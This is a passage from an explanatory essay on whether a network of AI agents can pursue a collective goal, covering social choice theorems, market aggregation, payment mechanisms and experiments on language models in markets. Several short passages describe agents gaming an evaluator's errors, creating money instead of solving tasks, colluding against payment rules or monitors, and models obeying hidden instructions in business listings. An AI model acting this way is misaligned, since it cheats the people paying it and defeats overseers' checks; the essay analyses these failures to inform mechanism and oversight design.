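- **Priority.** The auditors could vote only on the two tests and let those answers settle the verdict, in which case the charity would get the summary. Or they could vote on the verdict first and revise their answers about the tests. B's owner, who gets paid if the summary passes, would prefer the first method.
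- **Special support.** The network could adopt only answers with very large majorities. If there are *k* questions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* is enough to prevent contradictions. Here *k* is 3, so all three auditors would have to agree, and they don't agree on anything. List and Pettit warn that such a group could end up in "a state of suspended animation".

The other two options are to tolerate contradictions or to accept statements without accepting what follows from them. List and Pettit don't think a group could act sensibly if it did either.

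The same problem can arise from votes taken at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. An agent network could likewise vote for lower prices one month, more checking the next and higher profits the month after. Each decision would have majority support, but the network would be unable to carry out all three.

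### Adding up utilities

Arrow's theorem assumes that members report only rankings, so the network can't tell whether A prefers speed slightly or desperately. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, uses more information. It assumes that each member has a utility function and, when outcomes are uncertain, prefers whatever has the highest expected utility. It also assumes that the group has a utility function and behaves in the same way, and that it respects unanimous preferences. Under these assumptions, as Danan (2022) states in *Partial Utilitarianism*, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

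*U*(*x*) = *θ*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *θ*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *θ*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here *x* is an outcome, *u*ᵢ is member *i*'s utility function, and *θ*ᵢ is the weight the group gives member *i*. This always produces a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. The next table gives the three agents utilities that match their earlier rankings.

| | Speed | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's utility | 10 | 4 | 0 |
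| B's utility | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C's utility | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 15 | 14 | **16** |
| Total if A counts twice | **25** | 18 | 16 |
| Total if B counts twice | 15 | **24** | 22 |

Any of the three options can win depending on the weights, even if every agent's preferences stay the same. Harsanyi's assumptions don't settle which weights are right. Utility has no natural unit, so equal weights may not be as fair as they seem. If A's owner multiplied all of A's utilities by ten, A would make the same choices but count for ten times as much under equal weights.

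The table avoids this by giving every agent a scale from 0 to 10, which also decides how much each agent should count. A shared scale doesn't prevent cheating, either. With equal weights, A gets its last choice, cost. A can make accuracy win instead by claiming that accuracy is worth 7 to it rather than 4. B's owner can get the same result by running a second copy of B, so a network that weights agents equally needs a way to tell which agents are really separate.

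Under the theorem, if a group has a coherent goal and respects unanimity, that goal is a weighted sum of its members' goals. Some groups don't meet both conditions. For example, groups whose members disagree about probabilities often don't, because two agents may support the same gamble for opposite reasons, each expecting to win.

The original Lisbon network doesn't meet them either. Its four owners didn't share the cost of a subscription that could have profited them all, so they turned away a hundred charities a month. A network that maximised a weighted sum of the owners' profits, with a positive weight for each, would have bought the subscription. The network may still have a collective goal, such as summarising free papers cheaply, but that goal isn't a combination of what the owners want.

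### What a market maximises

In a market, nobody has to choose the weights, because money does the weighting. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved a result of this kind in 1959. They considered buyers with fixed budgets who compete for a fixed supply of goods. In equilibrium, prices are such that everything sells and each buyer spends its budget in the way it likes best. If the buyers' utilities have a suitable form (for example, if doubling everything a buyer gets doubles its utility), the equilibrium maximises

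Σᵢ *B*ᵢ log *u*ᵢ

where *B*ᵢ is buyer *i*'s budget. The logarithm means that each further gain to the same buyer adds less to the total.

For a simple case, take 100 hours of computing time for sale. Agent A wants the hours to make its deliveries faster and has 3 tokens. Agent D wants them for checking figures and has 1 token. Each one's utility is the number of hours it gets. If A gets *x* hours and D gets *y*, the market maximises

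3 log *x* + log *y*, with *x* + *y* = 100

The answer is 75 hours for A and 25 for D, at a price of 0.04 tokens an hour. One more hour would add 3/75 to the first term or 1/25 to the second. Both equal 0.04, so moving an hour from one agent to the other can't increase the total.

In this case, an outsider could correctly describe the two agents as one buyer that cares about both speed and checking, but more about speed. This description holds only while the budgets stay the same. If A pays D one token for some other service, they have 2 tokens each, they split the computing time equally, and the market maximises 2 log *x* + 2 log *y*. To the outsider, the "one buyer" would now seem to care as much about checking as about speed, even though the price is still 0.04, the two agents together still have 4 tokens, and both want what they wanted before.

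The goal may also drift in one direction. If faster deliveries bring in more customers and A's budget grows to 9 tokens while D's is still 1, A will get 90 of the 100 hours. The network will have moved towards speed, though nobody voted for that. The kidney patients have no tokens, so their weight is zero throughout.

Budgets are not fixed in most markets, because people's incomes depend on the prices of the things they sell. A change in prices therefore also changes how much each person's wishes count. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied how this affects excess demand, the amount of each good that people want beyond what is available, at every set of prices. One rational buyer's excess demand has to follow fairly strict patterns, but for a whole market they found only a few general restrictions: it changes smoothly with prices, it stays the same if all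 prices double, and the total value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they have to sell. With at least as many traders as goods, almost any pattern that meets these restrictions could come from rational traders.

Market demand for a good can rise as its price rises, and a market can have several different equilibria, though neither need happen in a particular market. Under standard assumptions, each equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Economists can then usually find a weighted sum of the participants' utilities that the equilibrium maximises. But if they need new weights every time prices change, the sum can only describe past behaviour. It would then not count as a collective goal on Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, which requires a goal to be useful for prediction.

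### Committees that sign contracts

The outsider who saw the two agents change their priorities might hope to make money from their inconsistency. Theorists often argue that a system that doesn't act as if it maximises a utility function must be wasting resources, and that competition will eliminate it. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that markets are an exception.

His example is a committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change, so the committee won't swap one pizza for the other, whichever it has. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent committee would swap freely. It also never makes a series of swaps that ends where it began, so nobody can charge it for one. No ordinary utility function describes the committee, because its preferences are incomplete.

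Suppose each member of a committee has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. He thinks a market works in this way. Its hidden variable is the distribution of wealth, which traders will never spontaneously agree to change at their own expense. Two markets with the same prices can therefore behave differently if different traders got rich in each.

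Wentworth later changed his mind, after Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected in a conversation reconstructed in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the objection in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that a committee with incomplete preferences usually misses opportunities its members could capture by signing a contract.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and sometimes get offers to exchange it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. John therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each sometimes allowed the change he now vetoes, they would end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. A random draw when they sign the contract decides which vetoes each of them gives up, with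 the odds chosen so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. The next table uses their utilities, with made-up chances.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance without a contract | Chance with a contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 40% | 50% |

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a contract raises David's expected utility from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. They argue that members will keep finding contracts like this until the group has complete preferences, at which point it acts like a single agent maximising one utility function. To economists who doubt that markets do this, they reply that if such contracts are missing, somebody could earn money by arranging them.

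The argument has several gaps, most of which Wentworth and Lorell point out. It assumes that members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts. If members have different beliefs about which offers will come, they may not agree on the odds, although they could perhaps bet on the difference. Negotiations can also break down. Contracts cost money to arrange, and members may hide how much they stand to gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, there is often no way to guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The contracts may therefore be missing because they would cost more than they are worth.

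AI agents might overcome some of these obstacles more easily than people do. They can negotiate quickly, and a smart contract can hold their money and carry out an agreed split. In Lisbon, the four owners could each put 75 tokens a month towards the subscription and earn 200 from the extra jobs, a gain of 125 each. The network would then start serving the hundred charities.

Contracts could make an agent network more like a single agent over time. But new agents that haven't signed any contract keep joining an open network. The terms also depend on bargaining power. B's owner could refuse to subscribe unless the other three paid the whole 300, in which case B would gain 200 and they would gain 100 each. Even if the combined goal were perfectly coherent, it would belong to the agents that signed. The owners could sign an equally profitable contract that leaves out side effects.

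### Goertzel's aggregated and blended goals

*Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes deliberately combining everybody's goals. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion, called coherent extrapolated volition, that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Goertzel preferred to start from the goals and beliefs that people actually have. He would be wary, for example, of a machine that overruled a man's decision to marry because it had worked out that a wiser version of him wouldn't want to.

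Goertzel's method searches for a set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets that members of the population hold, and evidence for its beliefs. A computer would look for the best overall set instead of repairing contradictions one at a time. In experiments with a reasoning program, Goertzel had found that repairing beliefs one by one could lead to a set very different from the original, even when there was a consistent set close to the original. The same could happen to a network that settled each contradiction in a separate vote.

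The similarity criterion produces a tie when applied to the three auditors, if the distance between two sets of answers is the number of questions on which they differ. Accepting the summary, with three yeses, is at a total distance of 4 from the auditors' answers, and so is adopting either D's answers or F's. Rejecting the summary becomes the closest option if the verdict counts for slightly more than the other two questions, and accepting it becomes the closest if the verdict counts for slightly less.

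The method therefore produces a consistent answer, but the answer depends on the weights somebody chooses, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The evidence criterion might break the tie, but the auditors disagree about what the evidence shows. Goertzel acknowledges that the method has many free parameters, including how to average, how to measure evidence and how to balance the four criteria. He calls this "a feature not a bug", because he sees the method as a way to generate a family of acceptable goal systems that people could debate.

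This is reasonable if some group has the authority to end the argument. On a network without central control, the members would have to vote on the parameters, and that vote could cycle too. Goertzel suggests choosing a similarity measure close to the ones people already use. But comparing measures requires another measure, and he would assume a default for that one.

Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, renamed the idea "coherent blended volition", because people kept taking the original name to mean an average. A blend combines the most important parts of different views into something new, and everyone has to agree that it contains enough of what matters to them. People would do most of this work themselves, in long discussions with those who disagree with them. Goertzel and Pitt model these discussions on a method that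 helped end apartheid in South Africa peacefully, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail.

Blending has one advantage over the methods that the theorems cover, because discussion can change the options and the members' preferences, both of which Arrow and Harsanyi take as given. A, B and C might realise that a shared database of side effects would make summaries faster, cheaper and more accurate. They would then all prefer this new option, and their cycle would disappear. In List and Pettit's terms, this is the convergence strategy, and the theorems do not rule it out.

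Nothing guarantees that the members' goals can be blended into one coherent goal. If every member has to accept the blend, each has a veto, and the network is again like Wentworth's committee, which keeps what it has when its members can't agree. Goertzel and Pitt accept that people sometimes have to agree to disagree. They suggest that an AGI could moderate the discussions and summarise the participants' views, but a moderator that chooses which proposals to put forward has much the same power as whoever decides the order of the votes.

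The result also depends on who takes part. Goertzel and Pitt hoped to blend the values of humanity as a whole. In Lisbon, probably only the four owners would have a veto, and a blend that satisfied all of them could still leave out the side effects.

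## Whether payments can make the network pursue a goal chosen from outside

If the four owners in Lisbon won't agree to look after the patients, the network's founders could try to make it profitable for them. The founders can't give orders to other people's agents, but they write the payment rule. Mechanism design is the study of rules under which self-interested participants produce a result chosen in advance.

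Let *G* measure how well the whole network behaves by the founders' standard, such as the total benefit patients get from its summaries. Each agent *i* tries to increase its own reward, *g*ᵢ. The founders must choose the rewards so that agents who care only about their own *g*ᵢ also increase *G*.

They could pay each agent for its own output, but then B would ignore any harm it did to the others' work. Or they could pay every agent *G* itself. That gives everyone the right aim, but in a network of 1,000 agents, B could hardly tell whether its pay rose because of something it did or because of the other 999.

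### Programs that buy the right to act

In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland proposed a way to pass credit back along a chain of programs. He called it the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Programs bid for the right to act next, and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. Rewards come from outside, usually when the task is finished.

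In Lisbon, the charity might pay A 20 tokens. A pays C 15 for the translation, C pays B 9 for the English summary, and B pays the network 2 for the charity's request. A makes a profit of 5, C of 6 and B of 7. If the charity stops buying because B's summaries are poor, A will offer C less, and C will then offer B less, even if A doesn't know that B was at fault.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that Holland's own systems never learned to link many programs together to solve interesting problems. They blame the way the programs shared rewards. Many programs were active at once, so a program could profit by being active when a reward arrived, even if it had made the result worse.

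Eric Baum's alternative was the Hayek machine, named after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices coordinate people who each know only a little. It follows three principles that also appear in Miller and Drexler's work: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. The machine auctions the entire problem to one agent at a time, and only that agent can work on it, sell it or collect a reward for it. A rich agent creates a slightly altered copy of itself, gives it some starting capital, and takes about a tenth of its profits. Agents also pay a small tax on the computing they use, and the machine deletes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital. If agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the system's total reward from outside.

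Baum and Durdanovic tested this on a puzzle that requires copying a tower of coloured blocks. Starting from random programs, the economy learned to copy nearly all towers 200 blocks high. The best rival method only managed towers of eight blocks, and it needed a hand-written function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Some of the Hayek runs also had this function. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes another version that could copy towers of any height when rewarded for partial progress. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

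Small changes to the rules ruined these results. When Baum and Durdanovic let lower bidders sometimes win the auction, the system never got beyond six blocks. When they let agents create money, the agents learned to do that instead of solving the puzzles.

### Making honest bids worthwhile

In Holland's auction the winner pays its own bid, so agents have a reason to bid less than a job is worth to them. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) used a Vickrey auction instead, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a job is worth 15 tokens to C and the next bid is 12, C pays 12 whether it bids 13 or 15. Bidding less than 15 might lose C a profitable job, and bidding more might win it an unprofitable one. C therefore does best by bidding 15, whatever the others bid.

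Chang and colleagues proved that honest bidding makes the group behave as well as it can if each agent values a turn at the total reward the group can expect when that agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. The guarantee is weaker in a chain of sales, because a turn's value then depends on later bids. Honest bidding is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its bid alone, but there can be bad equilibria too. For example, a turn might be worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids nothing, the first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to replace it.

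The payments may not balance either. If a seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, agents can keep raising their bids without paying more, which produces a bubble. Chang and colleagues solved both problems by making at least two copies of every agent, so that the two highest bids should be equal. In a test with four options worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the copied agents' bids came closest to the true values. This solution suits a laboratory that owns all the agents. In an open network, C's owner has no reason to create a rival for C, and if it ran both copies, it could make one of them bid low.

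*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent had only part of what a task required, such as one of four search tools. On a set of mathematics problems, the population's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. This beat the 51.9% scored by a single agent without these restrictions, but the population averaged only 43.9% over all its runs. The population did better on questions about company finances, where Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to see which ones mattered.

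| System | Average accuracy on finance questions |
| --- | --- |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% |
| Economy without auctions | 48.0% |
| Economy that doesn't copy rich agents | 33.5% |
| Economy that doesn't try new variants of failed agents | 26.0% |

The gain came mostly from replacing and copying agents, and less from the auctions. The auctions may have mattered less because each agent's bid was fixed when it joined, so prices could change only as agents came and went. The economies were also small, with 10 to 17 agents according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

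In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied a score for the finished work, and the economy had to determine which agents deserved the credit. That is an achievement, but the Lisbon founders have no such score.

### Paying for the difference an agent makes

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied large groups of learning agents with little or no central control. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they explain why paying every agent *G* often works badly and suggest paying each one for its effect on *G*. They called this "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would be like if he had never been born. Researchers now usually call it a difference reward:

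*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

Here *z* is everything the agents do, and *z*₋ᵢ is *z* without agent *i*'s actions. Agent *i* can't affect the second term, so anything it does to raise *D*ᵢ raises *G* by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of what the other agents contributed, so *D*ᵢ shows the effect of *i*'s own work more clearly.

Suppose the founders value a table of side effects at 10 and a table of doses at 6, and a second copy of either adds nothing. Two agents each have time to make one table.

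| What the two agents make | *G* | Pay by value of own table | Difference rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tables of side effects | 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| One of each | 16 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Two tables of doses | 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

If each agent receives the full value of its own table, both make tables of side effects, and the founders pay 20 for work worth 10. With difference rewards, an agent that duplicates the other's work earns nothing, so one of them switches to making a table of doses. *G* rises to 16, and the founders pay 16.

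### Why the payments may not add up

Suppose a job is worth 10 tokens and needs both a medical writer and a translator. If either is missing, the result is worth nothing, so each has a difference reward of 10 and the founders owe 20. They could recover the extra 10 by charging each agent a fixed 5 tokens to take part, which wouldn't change what the agents do once they have joined. But an agent would then lose 5 tokens whenever its partner failed, and on an open network it could decline to join.

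Bengt Holmström proved a related theorem about teams in 1982. When the client can see a team's final result but not how hard each member worked, no rule that always divides the full value of the result among the members will, in general, get all of them to work as hard as they should. Suppose two agents can each spend up to ten hours checking papers. Every hour adds 10 tokens to the value of the result and costs the agent 6, so both should work all ten hours, for a total value of 200. If one of them skips an hour, the value falls to 190, and the client can't tell which of them did it. To deter both, each agent's pay must be at least 6 lower at 190 than at 200, a total of 12. But if the two agents always share the whole value, their combined pay falls by only 10.

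His remedy was to bring in an outsider who can withhold money. If each agent gets 100 when the value reaches 200 and nothing otherwise, both will work the full ten hours. But if they work one hour too few, the outsider keeps the 190 they produced, which gives it a reason to make the team fail. A smart contract could destroy the money instead, but it would need a very accurate measure of the result, and a single accident would leave both agents unpaid.

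A similar problem arises when agents know their own costs but the founders don't. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed what are known as VCG payments for this case. Each agent reports its costs, and the rule selects the plan that appears best for everyone together, based on those reports. It then pays each agent the amount by which its participation makes the others better off, not counting payments.

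Suppose the medical writer's cost is 2, the translator's is 3, and the charity values the job at 10. The writer's participation gives the charity and the translator a combined gain of 10 − 3, so the writer receives 7. The translator receives 10 − 2, or 8. Neither can raise its own payment by exaggerating its costs, because that payment depends only on what the other agent reports. Each makes a profit of 5, which is the whole gain from the job, so a VCG payment is in effect a difference reward for agents with private information. But the agents receive 15 in total and the charity pays at most 10, so somebody has to supply the other 5. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, in general, no rule can always choose the best plan, make honest reporting each agent's best strategy and balance its budget.

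A network could cover the shortfall with newly created tokens, as Bittensor does when it pays its miners. The token holders would then be subsidising the founders' goal, and they might stop buying tokens if they didn't share it.

### What an open network lacks

A difference reward depends on what the result would have been without a particular agent. In a simulation, researchers can delete the agent and run the program again. In the real network, the founders could suspend B for a week, but the other agents would change what they did, so the test would measure more than B's contribution. To estimate that contribution by computer, the founders would need a model of all the other agents, including private ones like C.

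The rewards also assume that the founders know which agents are separate. Suppose that B can do a job worth 10 alone. Its owner could split B into two agents, each doing half of the work, with both halves needed to complete the job. Each agent would then earn a difference reward of 10, so the owner would collect 20 for the same work.

Cheap identities also make punishment weaker. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either use its reputation to attract work and do it honestly, or cheat once and start again under a new name. A good reputation is worth keeping, but it also brings in more money to steal. Suppose B would earn 20 tokens a month less for six months after starting again, and would pay 5 to register. Starting again would cost it 125 tokens, so it gains by cheating if it can take more than that. If it can take 150, a stake of more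 than 25 would deter it. However, Gatta and colleagues note that stakes make honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

Finally, VCG payments depend on agents not colluding. If the writer and the translator agree to report costs of zero, each receives 10 instead of 7 or 8. Chang and colleagues' pairs of copies would be even easier to corrupt, because one owner could control both bids. A monitor might notice collusion, but agents can communicate outside the network.

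### The judge that the contract needs

Even if the founders could solve all of these problems, they would still have to measure *G*, and a smart contract can't judge whether a summary is good. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in February 2026, under which an evaluator decides whether the client's deposit goes to the agent or back to the client.

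The agents are therefore paid for what the evaluator reports, which may be very different from *G*. In Lisbon, D checks only figures, so B earns nothing for an hour spent looking for missing side effects. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a large bonus for that part can be worse than a flat wage, because it draws effort away from the rest. A founder who raised the reward for a pass from D might well get summaries that have more accurate figures but list fewer side effects.

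Honest random errors in D's scores also cause trouble. Suppose B writes 100 versions of a summary and submits the one that D would score highest. If the versions vary in quality about as much as D's errors vary, roughly half of the winner's apparent advantage will be error. The winner is still better than average. But if B learns what causes the errors, it can produce them deliberately, and a higher score may then come with no improvement in the summary. Agents could then earn money without doing the work, much as agents did in Baum and Durdanovic's experiments when they found a way to create money.

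Paying the judge well doesn't solve this. D earns its fee whether a summary passes or fails, so it has no financial reason to favour B, but it also has little reason to check more carefully. A bonus for correct verdicts would require someone else to know the correct verdict. Paying judges to agree with one another, as Yuma consensus does, avoids that requirement but also rewards judges for making the same mistakes.

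Payments therefore work best where results are easy to check. For medical summaries, the founders would have to spend a good part of their budget checking results and improving the checks as agents learned to exploit them.

### How language models behave in markets

Mechanism design also assumes that agents respond sensibly to prices and offers. Researchers at Microsoft tested this in a simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Assistant agents looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers, and other agents answered for the businesses. A customer benefited only if the order met every requirement, such as two particular dishes and outdoor seating. The benefit was twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid.

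When each assistant saw the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. With an ordinary search, the leading models did worse, but still better than choosing at random or by price alone among businesses with the right menu. When the assistants received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

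Assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, B would gain more from replying faster than from writing better summaries, whatever the founders intended. Some models also sent all their payments to businesses whose descriptions contained hidden instructions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick. These models are now at least a year old, and none of the agents could learn from earlier purchases.

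Newer models have trouble even with simpler markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment, which showed that ordinary people quickly find an efficient price. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own price limit, and could make or accept offers over five rounds. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved, and the last column shows how far prices typically were from the theoretical price of $2.

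| Traders | Efficiency over five rounds | Price deviation in round five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| People in Smith's experiment | not given | 3.5% |

GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent until the round ended, and missed trades that would have profited both sides. They might have traded more if rounds had lasted longer than 300 turns. Struski and colleagues also warn against treating high prices as proof of collusion, because a monitor might then fine agents that were just bad at trading.

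The Lisbon charity's position is harder, because it can't judge a summary even after buying it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares human and AI traders in markets like this. When traders could verify which service they had received, efficiency rose from 0.13 to 0.34 among people but fell from 0.47 to 0.09 among language-model agents with no stated objective. Letting those agents build reputations raised efficiency from 0.47 to 0.78, but among agents given different instructions, reputations lowered it from 0.50 to 0.19. A network's founders can't assume that a rule that works for people will work for agents, or that it will still work when owners change their agents' instructions.

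Agents can complete ordinary deals. For a week in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. They made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total for 69 people, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Sellers who used the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers who used it paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker model didn't clearly notice that they were doing worse. If the same happened in Lisbon, owners of stronger agents would gradually collect more of the tokens, and their wishes would carry more weight in the market than the founders had planned.

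## How to tell whether a network has a goal, and which

If payments don't steer a network towards the goal its founders chose, the founders will want to know what goal, if any, it is pursuing instead. Asking the members won't tell them. Each of the four agents in Lisbon could describe its owner's instructions truthfully, and none would mention turning away a hundred charities a month.

Philosophers disagree about whether groups can have goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) traces the dispute to H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act, and that talk of a group acting is at most shorthand for what its members do. Peter French and others replied that a corporation is an agent in its own right.

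The behavioural approach avoids much of this dispute. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this idea to groups, and require the predictions to hold even when somebody changes the circumstances. Past behaviour alone is a poor guide because it usually fits many goals. If nobody had ever asked the Lisbon network for a paper behind a paywall, "summarise free papers" and "summarise any paper" would fit its record equally well. Complete indifference between all outcomes would also fit, because it fits any record.

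### Replacing many agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues begin with a causal game, a diagram of a situation in which several agents make decisions. Arrows run from each decision or chance event to whatever it affects. A second layer contains the rule behind each event. An agent's rule is its strategy, which can depend on the other rules. For example, B will write its summaries differently if D changes what it checks.

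A part of the diagram counts as an agent pursuing some utility function only if it responds rationally to every possible setting of the other rules. Responding rationally usually means choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility given those rules.

The next step is to draw a simpler diagram in which one agent replaces several. A translation τ turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and a translation ω does the same for interventions, which are deliberate changes to the rules. The simple model is faithful if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

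τ(outcome of *y* in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(*y*) in the simple model

An outcome here means the probabilities of the different results. Leaving the system alone counts as an intervention, so the simple model also has to match the system's undisturbed behaviour.

The actor–critic system, in which an actor tries to maximise a critic's predictions and the critic tries to predict rewards, passes this test. Suppose the left button turns on a green light 20% of the time and the right button 70% of the time. The chance of a reward is 0.9 if the light comes on and 0.1 if it doesn't. An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for the left button and 0.66 for the right, so the actor presses the right one. If an experimenter swaps the 0.9 and the 0.1, the critic's predictions become 0.74 for the left button and 0.34 for the right, and the actor moves to the left one. A single agent that maximised reward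 would do the same in both cases.

Someone who tested the parts separately would miss this. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed and swaps the chances of reward, the actor keeps pressing the same button. The critic never presses anything. Similarly, an assessor could examine A, B, C and D one at a time and find no sign of a goal that the four pursue together.

### Shared goals and fixed rules

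A group can also share a goal without being a collective agent. Suppose A and B each earn 1 token on a job if both use an old file format, 2 tokens if both use a new one, and nothing if their formats differ. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that two agents with the same utility function can get stuck with the worse option, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both would always choose the new format, so modelling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction when they are stuck.

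If A and B each assumed the other would adapt to its choice, they would both pick the new format, and the one-agent model would be faithful. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another, as well as on what they want.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that the members of a group can't form a non-trivial agent, one whose strategy changes under at least some intervention, if two conditions hold. The first is that each member follows the same rule whatever happens to the other rules. The second is that the simple model preserves every difference in the information on which the members act. A thermostat has a fixed rule of this kind. It switches on the heating when a room is cold, and it would send the same signal if someone had wired it to an air conditioner.

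This kind of result could reassure people who rely on one AI system to check another. If B and D secretly acted as one agent that wanted summaries to pass, D's checks would be worthless. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such proofs to rule out collusion, for example between AI systems debating each other before a judge.

But it is hard to establish that an AI agent's rule is fixed. A language model may behave differently after reading an announcement about prices, even if nobody has updated it. A population can also adapt when its members don't, as Pilgrim and colleagues' market of calculators did when copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. An assessor who left that replacement out of their model of the market could wrongly conclude that the market could not pursue any goal.

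### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups came. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen had the utility function

*u* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, presumably because it comes from industry, but lose from the total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The interventions reduced people's *a*, as a tax or a campaign might.

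The one-agent model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form. A country that maximises it chooses

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*

where α is the country's *a*/*b* and δ is its *d*/*b*. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences alter each country's α. The researchers then tested the model's predictions on 500 new interventions. The baseline for comparison was a forecast that the interventions would change nothing.

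| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result follows almost entirely from the set-up. VCG voting picks the level of pollution with the highest total utility for the country's citizens. The sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so the one-agent model is exactly right and any prediction error comes from the neural network. The median voting result is more interesting, because the one-agent model predicted it well even though median voting doesn't add up citizens' utilities.

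Each random dictator is rational, but the next one may want something different. This fits the idea that a country with no stable goal is hard to predict as an agent. But no forecast can anticipate a random draw, so the baseline did badly too. Comparing the predicted and actual probabilities of each outcome would separate the lack of a goal from bad luck.

There is also reason to be cautious about the two good results. The formula for *q* rearranges to α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*), so some value of α fits any level of pollution. This is a milder version of the problem with indifferent agents. A neural network that had learned only how interventions affect pollution could do well here even if the countries weren't behaving like agents, and a baseline in which nothing changes is easy to beat. A harder test would compare the one-agent model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming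 any goals. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism.

### Riedl's guessing game

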